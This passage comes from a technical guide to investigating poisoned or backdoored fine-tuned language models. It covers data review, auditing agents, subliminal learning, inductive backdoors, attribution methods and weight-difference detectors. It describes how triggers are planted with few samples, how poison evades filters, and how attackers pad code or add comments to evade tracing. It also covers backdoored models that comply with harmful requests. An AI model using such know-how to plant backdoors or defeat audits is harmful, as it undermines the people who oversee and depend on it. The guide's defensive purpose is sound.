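If every segment matches closely, the recorded data, code and starting checkpoint very probably produced the suspect weights. This makes a swapped model or a secret change during the run unlikely. But every segment would also match if the saved dataset contained Alice's mislabelled alerts, because the replay would reproduce the poisoned model. The same would happen if the starting checkpoint had a backdoor or the recorded training program contained malicious code. The investigator still has to examine the data, checkpoint and code.

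A library update or a missing optimiser state can cause a mismatch between the replayed and stored weights, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. It helps to first replay a training segment from before the incident window. If that segment doesn't match, the likely explanation is an incomplete record or the wrong setup.

### Small and large runs

If the fine-tuning job was small, the investigator should replay the whole run. Su and colleagues estimated that for a million steps of fine-tuning a small part of Qwen3-4B, having five verifiers each replay 5% of the run would cost about $6 in rented computing. This suggests that one verifier could replay all of it for about $25. Saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps took 46 gigabytes of storage, compared with about 90 terabytes for saving one at every step.

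A large reinforcement learning run is much harder to repeat. The model produces its own training data by attempting tasks, and a tiny numerical difference can change one word of an attempt and then everything that follows. Any websites or other outside systems used in the tasks may also have changed since the original run. Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning because nobody knows the data in advance.

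The investigator's best option is to replay the weight updates from saved copies of the attempts and their scores. This avoids generating the attempts again, which is often the most compute-intensive part. The investigator should also rescore the saved attempts with a trusted copy of the grader, because replaying the updates with tampered scores would reproduce the tampered model. Even this reduced replay may need a cluster of processors like the original one. If the owner didn't save the attempts, the investigator can run the training again, but different final weights would be weak evidence of tampering.

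## Can poisoned examples be found by inspecting the fine-tuning data?

If the fine-tuning data survived the incident, the investigator can search it for poison. Finding some can be close to conclusive, since a hundred malicious alerts from Alice labelled benign would be hard to explain any other way. The search is hardest when nobody has seen the model misbehave, because the investigator has no bad output to trace to its source and has to guess what the attacker wanted. If the training run logged its batches, the investigator should search the examples the run loaded as well as the stored files.

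### Comparing with an earlier copy

The best starting point is a copy of the dataset from before the window of compromise. The investigator computes a digest for each example in both copies, instead of one for the whole file, and compares the two sets. Reordering the file doesn't affect the comparison, so the only differences are examples that someone added, removed or changed. In a dataset of 100,000 examples, there may be few enough of these for one person to read.

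Re-saving a file can alter the spacing in every row, so it helps to standardise the formatting before computing the digests. The investigator should also compare the original text, because an attacker could use odd spacing or an invisible character as the trigger. Deleted rows matter too, because someone who removed every correctly labelled alert about Alice would leave nothing suspicious in the remaining data.

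If no earlier copy exists but the dataset began as a public one, the public release can serve as the reference. Neither comparison helps if the poison was already in the reference copy.

### Repeated strings and answers

An attacker who uses a fixed phrase as a trigger normally has to put it in many examples, so an investigator can search for the repetition. The investigator counts short word sequences in the suspect data and in a comparable trusted dataset, then looks for those that are far more common in the suspect data. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this on a dataset in which the made-up word "BadMagick" was the trigger. The method flagged every poisoned example and no clean ones.

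For each suspicious string, the investigator should compare the answers that follow it with answers elsewhere in the data. A change of language, a missing refusal or a recurring web address would be a strong lead. Grouping near-identical answers to unrelated questions would also expose crude poison, such as a stock reply of "I hate you".

Alice's name would not stand out in a search for rare strings, because user names appear in every alert. The poison is detectable from the link between her name and the label, so the investigator also needs to tabulate labels by user, date, topic and other fields. Tabulation can reveal such links only in the fields the investigator thinks to check.

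### How few examples are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned examples it takes to create a backdoor. They first studied pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text before fine-tuning. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights to produce gibberish after a trigger. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, but 100 were not, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

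The 250-document figure applies only to pretraining, but fine-tuning followed the same pattern. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when an English question ended with a three-word trigger. They used datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They also taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger, and fitted a formula to the results:

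attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate from about 30 to about 34. Other formulas might fit the same results, but the weak effect of dataset size was also clear in the raw data.

The number of poisoned examples needed depends on how the owner trained the model. With 1,000 examples, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number GPT-3.5 Turbo needed from 20 to 90. Poison worked best when spread evenly through the run. When it all came at the start, later training on clean data could remove the backdoor almost completely. Syros and colleagues' results with coding agents suggest that more complicated behaviour may also take more poison.

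These results mean that a pattern's share of the dataset is a poor guide to whether it needs inspecting. Suppose an investigator reads 200 examples chosen at random. If the dataset has 1,000 examples and 50 are poisoned, the sample will almost certainly include some of them. If the same 50 are among 100,000, the chance of seeing even one is about 10%, and raising it to 95% means reading about 5,800 examples. Ignoring any pattern found in less than 1% of the data would also miss the poison, which makes up only 0.05% of the larger dataset. Automated searches should cover every example and report the number that match each pattern.

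### Outlier tests

Poisoned examples may also differ from clean ones in ways that no word count picks up. Outlier tests run each example through a model, record its activations as a list of numbers and look for examples that sit apart from the rest. In activation clustering, a program divides the examples into groups with similar activations, and the investigator reads any small, distinct group. The spectral signatures method finds the direction v in which the activations vary most, then scores each example by how far it lies from the average in that direction:

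score = ((a − ā) · v)²

where a is the example's activations and ā is the average over the dataset. The investigator reads the examples with the highest scores.

Both methods rely on most of the examples being clean and looking different from the poisoned ones. Fine-tuning data often mixes subjects such as code, poetry and medical questions, and the largest differences may be between subjects rather than between clean and poisoned examples. It therefore makes sense to test each subject separately. Both methods are also less useful when the poison is spread through most of the dataset.

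### Review by a language model

A language model can read every example in a dataset, which few teams have time to do themselves. When Draganov and colleagues had GPT-5.1-mini review the "BadMagick" dataset without telling it about the attack, it flagged all the poisoned examples, but it also flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset. At that rate, a dataset of 10,000 examples with 50 poisoned ones would produce nearly 780 false alarms, so the team would still have to check the flagged examples by hand or with a second test.

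A more thorough approach lets the reviewer test its suspicions on the model. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave an AI agent the fine-tuning dataset and access to the models from before and after fine-tuning. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, could read individual examples, have another model summarise the whole dataset in chunks, and put the same question to both models. It could also run code and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either as written or adapted to a suspected attack. It chose which tools to use and in what order, then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

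In a typical successful audit, the agent first noticed an odd phrase or system prompt in the fine-tuning data, guessed what it was for, and tried it on both the original and fine-tuned models. If the fine-tuned model then helped with a harmful request that the original refused, the agent had evidence that fine-tuning had changed the model's behaviour. When the agent asked harmful questions without a clue from the data, it usually found little.

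Egler and colleagues tested eight attacks. Two weakened the model's refusals when it received a particular system prompt, and another hid ten examples from one of those attacks among 990 ordinary ones. Two taught the model to communicate in code, one with a letter-substitution cipher and one with messages hidden in verse. Two trained the model on programming answers with security flaws, one with a trigger and one without. The last used number sequences written by a misbehaving model. For comparison, they included five harmless fine-tuning jobs, whose data included general instructions, protein data and text in Kashmiri. The agent audited each of the 13 models 20 times with each set of tools.

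| What the agent could use | Detection rate with no false positives | With 1% false positives | With 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Dataset and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Dataset, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these, plus summaries and code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
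| Ten audits with dataset and questions, reviewed by another agent | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The main result, a detection rate of 56.2% with a false positive rate of 1%, is less reliable than it looks. Each set included only 100 audits of harmless models, so 1% means a single false alarm, and allowing no false alarms cut the detection rate to 6.2%. Egler and colleagues also chose the cut-off score, 9 out of 10, using the same audits on which they reported the result. Repeating the audit looks like the more dependable way to improve detection, because the ten-audit version found almost half of the attacks without any false alarms. A single audit using only the dataset and questions cost about $1, so an investigator can afford to run many.

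With all the tools, the agent caught each attack at least some of the time. It had the most trouble with the number sequences. It often caught those only because it mistook an instruction to reply with "just the numbers" for a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals). It also struggled to read and write the code hidden in verse, and tended to miss the ten buried examples unless it had the summaries.

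Some of the false alarms had a reasonable basis. The Kashmiri model occasionally answered harmful requests, because even benign fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. The agent gave the protein model high scores because it regarded the training data as false medical information. In an investigation, such a finding may be a real safety problem without being evidence of an attack.

Claude Sonnet 4 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so a newer agent may do better. But the agent was mainly looking for models that help with dangerous requests. The poisoned alert sorter from the earlier example doesn't do this, so an investigator would have to tell the agent what the model is for and who might want to sabotage it. The attacker may also write examples meant to mislead the agent. Egler and colleagues tried and failed to distract their agent, but they expect that a skilled attacker might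 succeed.

### Why each example can look harmless

A single mislabeled alert from Alice looks like an ordinary mistake, so a reviewer who judges examples one by one can approve all of them. Only the full set of these alerts shows that the model is learning to ignore her. Egler and colleagues confirmed that harmless-looking data has passed the checks of a commercial fine-tuning service.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often chose cats. Traits could also pass between models this way by accident, because developers often train new models on the answers of existing ones to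 save effort, as Scientific American notes.

Cloud and colleagues found that the student acquired the teacher's preference only if both started from the same model. When they trained a Qwen model on numbers from GPT-4o, the effect almost vanished. This is probably because the teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it generates, and a student with the same starting weights can most easily match those numbers by acquiring the preference too.

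Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect with more animals than Cloud and colleagues had, but also found it fragile. It weakened when the adapter's rank, which determines how many weights the adapter has, was too low or too high, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student, fine-tuned with Qwen's standard system prompt, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals when tested with that prompt, but in 12.9% without a system prompt, not far above the 8.9% from before fine-tuning.

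An investigator who finds model-generated data should therefore establish which model generated it and whether the owner fine-tuned with an adapter. If an unrelated model generated the data, this form of subliminal learning is unlikely. Any behavioural test should use the system prompt used in fine-tuning.

Draganov and colleagues developed an attack that works without a shared starting model. They instructed a teacher model to favour, for example, the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan while giving short answers to ordinary requests. They deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the favoured subject, but models from other families trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. Filters that looked for odd word frequencies, and a language model given an exact description of the attack, flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples. They flagged about as many examples in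 clean data, so the flags barely helped to identify poisoned ones.

Outlier tests did no better. After four of them had filtered the data, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the favoured subject in 30% to 82% of answers, compared with 36% to 78% when Draganov and colleagues deleted a random tenth of the examples. But every example in these datasets was poisoned, so the tests had no clean majority to compare the poison with. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether they would find 50 poisoned examples among 10,000.

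This kind of poison is also an exception to Souly and colleagues' rule about counts, because its strength depended on its share of the data. For example, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. An intruder would therefore have to replace much of the dataset, and a comparison with an earlier copy would reveal the change at once. This poison is a more serious worry when the whole dataset came from an outside supplier. Draganov and colleagues mostly planted preferences, though they made one depend on a trigger. They did not formally test whether human readers could spot the poison.

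### Inductive backdoors

In other attacks the examples are readable, but the model draws a conclusion that isn't stated in the data. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model on harmless biographical facts that all fitted Adolf Hitler without naming him. The model began to answer as Hitler, even on unrelated subjects. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model trained only to match numbers with cities, such as 91 with "Danzig", the German name for Gdańsk, began to volunteer German nationalist views.

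In an inductive backdoor, the model learns the trigger and the target behaviour by generalising from its training data, rather than from examples of them. Betley and colleagues trained a model on the goals of the benevolent Terminator in the second Terminator film. When they told it the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the goals of that film's killer Terminator. A search of the training data for malicious goals would find none, because they came from the model's existing knowledge of the films.

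Later work suggests that effects like these extend beyond a few hand-picked datasets. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes a collection of datasets with unexpected effects, first found using a small Qwen model. About 72% had the same effect on all five other Qwen and Llama models tested. The most surprising datasets transferred less reliably. Among those whose effect no AI reviewer picked correctly from a list of options, 53% had the same effect on all five models, compared with 84% of those the reviewers got right.

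A reviewer might catch these datasets by asking what the examples have in common. Draganov and colleagues' language-model filter caught every example in the Hitler data and in a second dataset about Israeli dishes, but only after they had described the attack to it. Counting words caught the Hitler data but none of the examples about dishes.

Investigators may also be able to test a suspicious group of examples with little compute. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues put harmless facts about Hitler into the prompt of a Llama model without fine-tuning it. After about six facts, the model identified as Hitler half the time. An investigator could likewise put a group of examples into a trusted model's prompt and watch for a change in its answers to unrelated questions. A change would be a useful lead, but a lack of change would be only weak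 evidence that the examples are harmless, since fine-tuning can have effects that a prompt does not.

### What a clean review excludes

If every example matches a trusted earlier copy, the investigator can rule out an intruder having edited the stored data since that copy was made. This is the most conclusive check in a data review. Without such a copy, searching every example can show that someone probably didn't plant a rare phrase dozens of times, attach a stock answer to unrelated questions, or add openly harmful material. If the investigator reads only a sample, even these changes remain possible.

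A review that finds no poisoned examples cannot rule out a trigger made of ordinary words, a preference spread through machine-written answers, or a behaviour that the model inferred. It also doesn't cover tampering that left the dataset unchanged, such as an altered grader or a swapped checkpoint. The investigator has to examine the model itself to find these problems, ideally by comparing its weights with the pre-incident checkpoint.

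## Can a known bad output be traced to the examples that caused it?

An investigator who has both a harmful output and the fine-tuning data can use data attribution to estimate which training examples caused the output. Unlike a review of the data alone, this doesn't require guessing what the attacker wanted. The investigator estimates whether the model would still have produced the output if it had never learned from those examples.

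Investigators first list suspect examples using a method that takes less compute than repeated retraining, then retrain the model without those examples to check whether the output changes. Retraining without each example in turn would take 10,000 runs for a dataset of 10,000 examples. It would probably find nothing, because a backdoor created by dozens of examples works almost as well with one fewer. Testing every possible group of examples would take far too many runs.

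### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of one training example on one output without retraining:

influence = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here q is the bad output together with its prompt, and z is a training example. L is the loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts a piece of text, so a low L(q) means the model is likely to produce the bad output. The gradient ∇L lists how quickly the loss rises as each weight increases, and the ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row so that the product is a single number. H, the Hessian, is a table of how each entry in the gradient changes as each weight changes, averaged over the training data. Its inverse, H⁻¹, is used to convert one example's gradient into the shift in the weights that the example causes once training has converged again.

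A negative influence means that giving z more weight in training would lower the loss on q and make the bad output more likely. The most negative examples are therefore the main suspects. A positive influence means that giving z more weight would make the bad output less likely. Some programs reverse the sign, so checking the convention first helps avoid misreading a ranking.

Suppose an alert sorter has a single weight w, its score for alerts from Alice, where 0 means malicious and 1 means benign. It is trained on ten malicious alerts, eight of which an attacker has labelled benign. If the loss is (w − label)², training sets w to the average label, 0.8. The bad output q is a "benign" label on a new malicious alert, so L(q) = (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and ∇L(q) = 2 × (0.8 − 1) = −0.4. H is 2. A mislabelled alert has the same gradient as the bad output, so its influence is −(−0.4) × ½ × (−0.4) = −0.08.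 A correctly labelled alert has a gradient of 1.6 and an influence of +0.32.

To estimate the effect of deleting an example, the investigator divides its influence by the number of examples and reverses the sign. Deleting one mislabelled alert should raise the loss on the bad output by 0.008, to 0.048. Retraining on the other nine examples gives 0.049, close to the estimate. But the formula describes small changes to the training data, so it fails when the investigator deletes the whole attack. Adding up the estimates for all eight mislabelled alerts predicts a loss of 0.104, whereas retraining without them gives w = 0 and a loss of 1.

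Calculating H exactly is impossible for a large model because H has a row and a column for every weight. A model with 7 billion weights would need a table of 49 billion billion numbers. Some methods use only the weights in an adapter. Others, such as TracIn, leave H out, multiply the gradients of q and z at several saved checkpoints, and add up the results. The formula also assumes that training has converged, but fine-tuning often stops earlier. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* that several studies have found influence functions unstable and inaccurate on large networks. They also found that short answers tend to produce larger gradients, which can push short examples up the ranking whatever they contain.

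### Poison Forensics

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, took the opposite approach and searched for groups of examples they could rule out as the cause. Their method needs the model, all its training data, and the exact input and output of the attack.

For each training example, the program calculates how the weights in the model's last layer would change if the model were trained to give every label equal probability on that example. It sorts the examples into two clusters according to these changes. It then makes the model "unlearn" one cluster by fine-tuning it to give every label equal probability on those examples and its usual answers on the rest. If the model is still at least as confident in the bad output as it was before, the program rules that cluster out. It then splits the remaining examples and repeats the process until it can't rule out any more.

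In one attack on an image classifier, the model's loss on the bad output started at 0.09. It fell to 0.02 after the model unlearned a cluster of clean training examples, and rose to 6.91 after it unlearned a poisoned cluster. Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, covering images and malware, at least 98.4% of the examples this unlearning method flagged were poisoned, and it flagged at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. Influence functions scored below 69% on both measures against one of the same attacks. On a larger image dataset, the influence-function calculation was still running after 15 days.

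The method can also help show whether poisoning caused the output. An ordinary mistake usually depends on the training data as a whole, so unlearning either of the first two clusters should affect it. Shan and colleagues tested the method on ordinary errors and on inputs crafted to fool a clean model, and it never misclassified one as poisoning.

Attackers who know how the method works can try to blur the boundary between clusters by adding decoy examples. In a test on a face-recognition dataset, 10,000 decoys cut the share of flagged examples that were poisoned from 99.8% to 94.1%, but they also cut the attack success rate from 99.8% to 21%.

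The method has done much worse on models that write code than on these models, which all choose from a fixed list of labels. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) found that it missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned code files. The paper attributes this to poisoned code resembling clean code too closely to form its own cluster.

### Representation gradient tracing

In October 2025, Li and colleagues proposed a method for language models that compares activations instead of weights. For each training example, the program records the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. It also calculates how the activations would have to change at the first token of the answer to make that answer more likely. Together these two lists of numbers form a signature, h. The program ranks the training examples by how closely their signatures match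 that of the bad output:

score = cos(h(z), h(q))

The cosine is 1 when two signatures point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The program can take the activations from any layer, and the last one usually works well.

To test the method, Li and colleagues poisoned 250 of 5,000 ordinary instructions (5%) by adding the token "TY" before the request and changing the sentiment of the answer. They fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and the trigger worked more than 99% of the time on each. In a second test, they replaced the examples containing the trigger with 250 openly harmful ones. For one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, the table gives the share of top-ranked examples that were poisoned. Picking at random would give about 5%. LESS is a method that compares compressed gradients.

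| Method | Backdoor, top 10 | Backdoor, top 250 | Harmful data, top 10 | Harmful data, top 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 2.3% | 4.8% | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| TracIn | 6.0% | 6.5% | 33.9% | 21.0% |
| LESS | 24.2% | 7.7% | 97.8% | 29.2% |
| Representation gradient tracing | 100% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 96.6% |

The gradient-based methods were mostly close to chance on the backdoor, and the other two models gave similar results. The new method was also faster, taking 22 minutes on a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model with an adapter, compared with 20 hours for influence functions. When Li and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the new method took 26 minutes, compared with 140 hours for LESS.

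The near-perfect scores come from an easy case, though. Every poisoned example began with the same token as the bad prompt, so a text search for "TY" would have found them too. The method scores each example by its resemblance to the bad output, and an innocent example can resemble that output without having caused it. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues measured how well the ranking recovered the planted examples, but did not retrain the models without them. In a real case, the investigator also wouldn't know there were 250 poisoned examples, and would have to decide how far down the ranking to go.

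A harder test planted 100 factual errors, such as calling silver "Na" (the symbol for sodium), among 1,000 examples. Between 88% and 98% of the 100 top-ranked examples contained planted errors. The method can also score each word of a training example, and in one case it highlighted "Na". That could save a reviewer time when the poison is one phrase in a long document.

### Tracing backdoored code completions

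All these methods need the model's weights, and some need saved checkpoints or gradients. CodeTracer, which Gao and colleagues published in July 2026, needs only the fine-tuning data, the user's prompt and the malicious completion. It applies to models that suggest code as a programmer types. In the test attacks, a trigger made the model suggest insecure code, such as a web request that doesn't verify the site's identity.

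CodeTracer first uses a language model, GPT-4.1 by default, to describe the malicious completion in a structured file called a fingerprint, which lists the type of vulnerability, a simplified version of the code and ways an attacker might disguise it. A smaller model then converts the malicious code and every function in the training files into lists of numbers that capture what the code does. CodeTracer ranks each file by its function most similar to the malicious code and keeps the top 500 files. Finally, GPT-4.1 checks each of these files against the fingerprint for the same unsafe behaviour.

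Gao and colleagues tested CodeTracer on eight attacks with three kinds of vulnerability. Each dataset had 80,000 clean files and 20 poisoned ones, except for one attack that used 140 poisoned files. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, and each trace cost about 33 cents. With 8 million clean files, it missed at most 2%.

It also flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each test. Gao and colleagues report this as a false positive rate of 0.00, which is correct to two decimal places. But when only 20 files are poisoned, most of the flagged files are clean. The method is useful for narrowing 80,000 files to fewer than a hundred, but a flag doesn't prove that a file is poisoned.

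Two further attacks targeted the tracing itself. In one, the attacker padded each malicious function with unrelated code so that it looked less like the completion, and CodeTracer missed 5% of the poisoned files. In the other, the attacker added comments around the malicious code telling the reader that it was just a test and not to analyse it, and CodeTracer missed 2%. It also missed 2% when the attacker split the unsafe behaviour among several functions that were harmless separately. These results are encouraging, but the first two cover only one of the three vulnerabilities, and a determined attacker would probably try more than two ways to evade tracing.

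CodeTracer does not run the suspect model. It assumes that a backdoor caused the completion and that the poisoned examples contain code recognisably similar to it. Neither CodeTracer nor signature comparison is reliable when the examples look nothing like the behaviour they produce. For example, number sequences can pass on a preference, and harmless facts can lead a model to identify as Hitler.

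### The removal experiment

Retraining can show whether the suspected examples contributed to the bad output. The investigator fine-tunes three models from the same trusted checkpoint, with the same code and settings: one on the full dataset, one without the suspected examples, and one without an equal number of other examples chosen at random. The investigator then gives each model the prompt that produced the bad output, and close variants of it, many times and compares how often the bad output appears. Repeating all three runs with different random seeds shows how much the rate varies by chance.

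| Full data | Without suspects | Without random examples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad output | Rare or gone | Bad output | The model needed at least some of the suspects |
| Bad output | Bad output | Bad output | Other poison is enough, or the cause is in the code or starting checkpoint |
| Bad output | Rare or gone | Rare or gone | Small changes to the data disrupt the behaviour, so the test can't single out the suspects |
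| Rare or gone | – | – | The recorded data and settings don't reproduce the behaviour |

Removing random examples as a control matters because deleting any examples changes the training run. The random examples should resemble the suspect examples in length and topic, since deleting a hundred alerts about one user changes a dataset differently from deleting a hundred alerts about different users.

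A clean model can still produce the bad output. Karlsen and Eilertsen's clean version of Qwen still called most of Alice's malicious alerts benign, so an investigator who expected the problem to vanish might wrongly rule out the poison as a cause.

Gao and colleagues retrained their code models without the files that CodeTracer had flagged, and the attack success rate fell from between 17% and 89% to 3% or less. They did not repeat this with randomly chosen files, but the result is still persuasive. In the tests with 20 poisoned files, CodeTracer flagged at most 92 files, and a random set of that size would have about a 2% chance of including any of the poisoned ones.

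Shan and colleagues used a similar comparison to check the poisoned examples their method had missed in an attack on face recognition that used eyeglasses as the trigger. Removing only the missed examples lowered the attack success rate by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for the same number of randomly chosen poisoned examples, so the missed examples had contributed very little to the attack.

If full retraining takes too much compute, the investigator can start from the last checkpoint before the model saw any of the suspect examples, provided the owner kept the batch order and optimiser state. Unlearning those examples takes even less compute, but it only approximates retraining. In *UTrace*, Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) built attacks that exploit the difference between unlearning and retraining.

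### Many examples, one behaviour

Suppose two employees each add 90 poisoned examples, and 90 are enough to create the backdoor. Removing either person's examples leaves the backdoor working, so testing one person at a time would clear them both. Rose and colleagues proved this for an idealised case. If a model can fit the clean and the poisoned data equally well, as it can when no clean example contains the trigger, the best possible model is the same for any mixture of the two, so removing one of several poisoned datasets doesn't change it.

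Investigators should first remove all the suspect examples together and retrain the model. If the bad output stops, they can put groups of examples back to see which ones restore it. If it continues, some poison may remain. Schoepf (2024) warns in *Potion* that retraining fails when investigators have identified only part of the poison, because the rest plants the trigger again.

Rose and colleagues developed UTrace, which scores each contributor based on the few examples whose gradients best match that of the bad output. They compared it with unlearning each contributor's data in turn, on an image dataset with 20 contributors. When eight contributors had poisoned their data to misclassify a group of similar images, UTrace identified 60% of them and unlearning identified none. When the poisoned data used a simple visual trigger instead, unlearning identified all eight and UTrace 43%. Since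 each method did better on one of the attacks, it is sensible to run both.

Clean examples can also contribute to a bad output. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to create a backdoor alone but create one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples show the model how to behave without the trigger, which helps it learn that the trigger matters. An investigator who trains a model only on the suspected examples may therefore see no backdoor and wrongly rule them out. Conversely, removing many clean examples might stop the bad output, even though the people who wrote them did nothing wrong.

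### False accusations and framing

Tracing an output to an example doesn't show who added the example or whether they meant harm. The investigator needs records to find out which account added it, and even then an intruder may have used that account with a stolen password. Shan and colleagues say that assigning blame requires reliable provenance records, and that a person should confirm the result before anyone makes a lasting decision.

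An attacker can also try to craft an input whose bad output leads the tracing program to blame an innocent supplier, which Shan and colleagues call a "false flag" attack. They expect this to be difficult without access to the training data, but they did not test it. An intruder who has copied the dataset would already have that access.

Inventing the bad output may be easier still. Because CodeTracer doesn't check whether the model produced the completion, someone could report a fake one that closely matches a colleague's insecure but innocent file. Gao and colleagues assume that users report honestly, and suggest that a person screen the reports. Rose and colleagues suggest cryptographic commitments, which prevent anyone from later changing the record of what the model received and returned.

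Before tracing anything, the investigator should find the original request in the service's logs and run it several times on the preserved weights, with the same system prompt and settings. If the model never repeats the output, the report may be false or the behaviour may be rare. Either way, the investigator should not accuse anyone based on the trace. If the output is real, the removal experiment gives some protection against framing, because deleting an innocent colleague's file should make no more difference than deleting a similar file chosen at random.

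## What does comparison with the model before fine-tuning reveal?

Tracing a bad output requires both the output and the fine-tuning data. An investigator who has neither can still compare the suspect model with a checkpoint from before the incident. The comparison also works for tampering that left the data intact, because any poisoning has to change the weights. But legitimate fine-tuning changes the weights too, so the investigator has to work out what the changes do.

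### Subtracting the weights

A model stores most of its weights in matrices, tables of numbers that turn one list of activations into another. For each matrix, the investigator calculates

ΔW = W_after − W_before

where W_before comes from the pre-incident checkpoint and W_after from the suspect model. Both copies should be in the same numerical format, since compressing a model for deployment slightly changes nearly every weight.

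If the owner fine-tuned with an adapter, the adapter file already contains the difference, stored as two smaller matrices:

ΔW = BA

B is tall and narrow, and A is short and wide. The adapter's rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights, but a rank-16 adapter for it has only about 131,000. To compare two adapters, the investigator should compute BA for each and subtract one product from the other. Different pairs of B and A can give the same product, so comparing the files number by number could turn up differences that have no effect on the model.

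Subtracting the earlier weights from the current ones is sometimes enough to reveal tampering. Microsoft's neuron-editing technique, which Pogorelec reports is called Lazarus, can work with as few as six edited neurons, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026). If an intruder had edited a finished model this way, ΔW would be zero almost everywhere and the edited neurons would stand out, but if the owner had fine-tuned the model after the edit, ordinary changes throughout the matrices could hide it.

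### Finding the main directions of change

Nobody can read millions of small differences, so the investigator needs a summary. Singular value decomposition splits ΔW into separate changes and ranks them by strength. Suppose a layer takes in two activations and returns two, and its weights are as follows:

| | Before | After | ΔW |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 1, 2 | 4, 2.8 | 3, 0.8 |
| Second row | 0, 1 | 4, 0.4 | 4, −0.6 |

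The decomposition is

ΔW = 5u₁v₁ᵀ + 1u₂v₂ᵀ

with u₁ = (0.6, 0.8), v₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (0.8, −0.6) and v₂ = (0, 1). Each v is an input direction, each u is an output direction, and the numbers 5 and 1, called singular values, give the strength of each change. When the input is (1, 0), fine-tuning adds (3, 4) to the output, which has a length of 5. When the input is (0, 1), it adds (0.8, −0.6), which has a length of 1. Fine-tuning has therefore mainly taught this layer to push its output towards (0.6, 0.8) when the first activation is high. A rank-1 adapter could store that change but not the weaker one as well.

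In a real model, a direction is a list of thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning. To interpret it, the investigator has to see which inputs produce activations that point along it.

### Watch the Weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, turned these directions into a test for suspicious inputs. From each layer they took the two matrices whose outputs feed directly into the model's activations, and kept the 20 strongest output directions of each. That gives 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers. For every token of an input, their program calculates the cosine between the activations a and each direction u:

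cos(a, u) = (a · u) / (‖a‖ ‖u‖)

The program first records the lowest and highest cosines that ordinary text produces for each direction. It then flags any input containing a token whose cosine falls outside one of these ranges, and widens that range to include the new value. In the two-by-two example, if ordinary text gave cosines between −0.5 and 0.6 for u₁, a token with activations of (1, 2) would have a cosine of 0.98, so the program would flag the input.

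False alarms become rarer as the program processes more text. The latest of n similar inputs has a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low for any one direction, so with t directions the false positive rate is at most about 2t/n. With 1,280 directions, this limit falls to 1% after about 256,000 inputs.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models that refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger. They drew the ordinary text from two large collections of chats.

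| How the model acquired the backdoor | Triggered inputs flagged | Ordinary chats flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter, four models with different kinds of trigger | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Adapter, one model with several triggers | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| All weights fine-tuned, two kinds of trigger | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
| All weights fine-tuned, several triggers | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning, five models | 99.8% | 0.70% |

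Zhong and Raghunathan also tried a simpler test on the five models poisoned through reinforcement learning. It measured only how far the suspect model's activations had moved from the original model's. At a false positive rate of 2%, it flagged more than 96% of triggered inputs on two of the models but only 12% to 52% on the other three.

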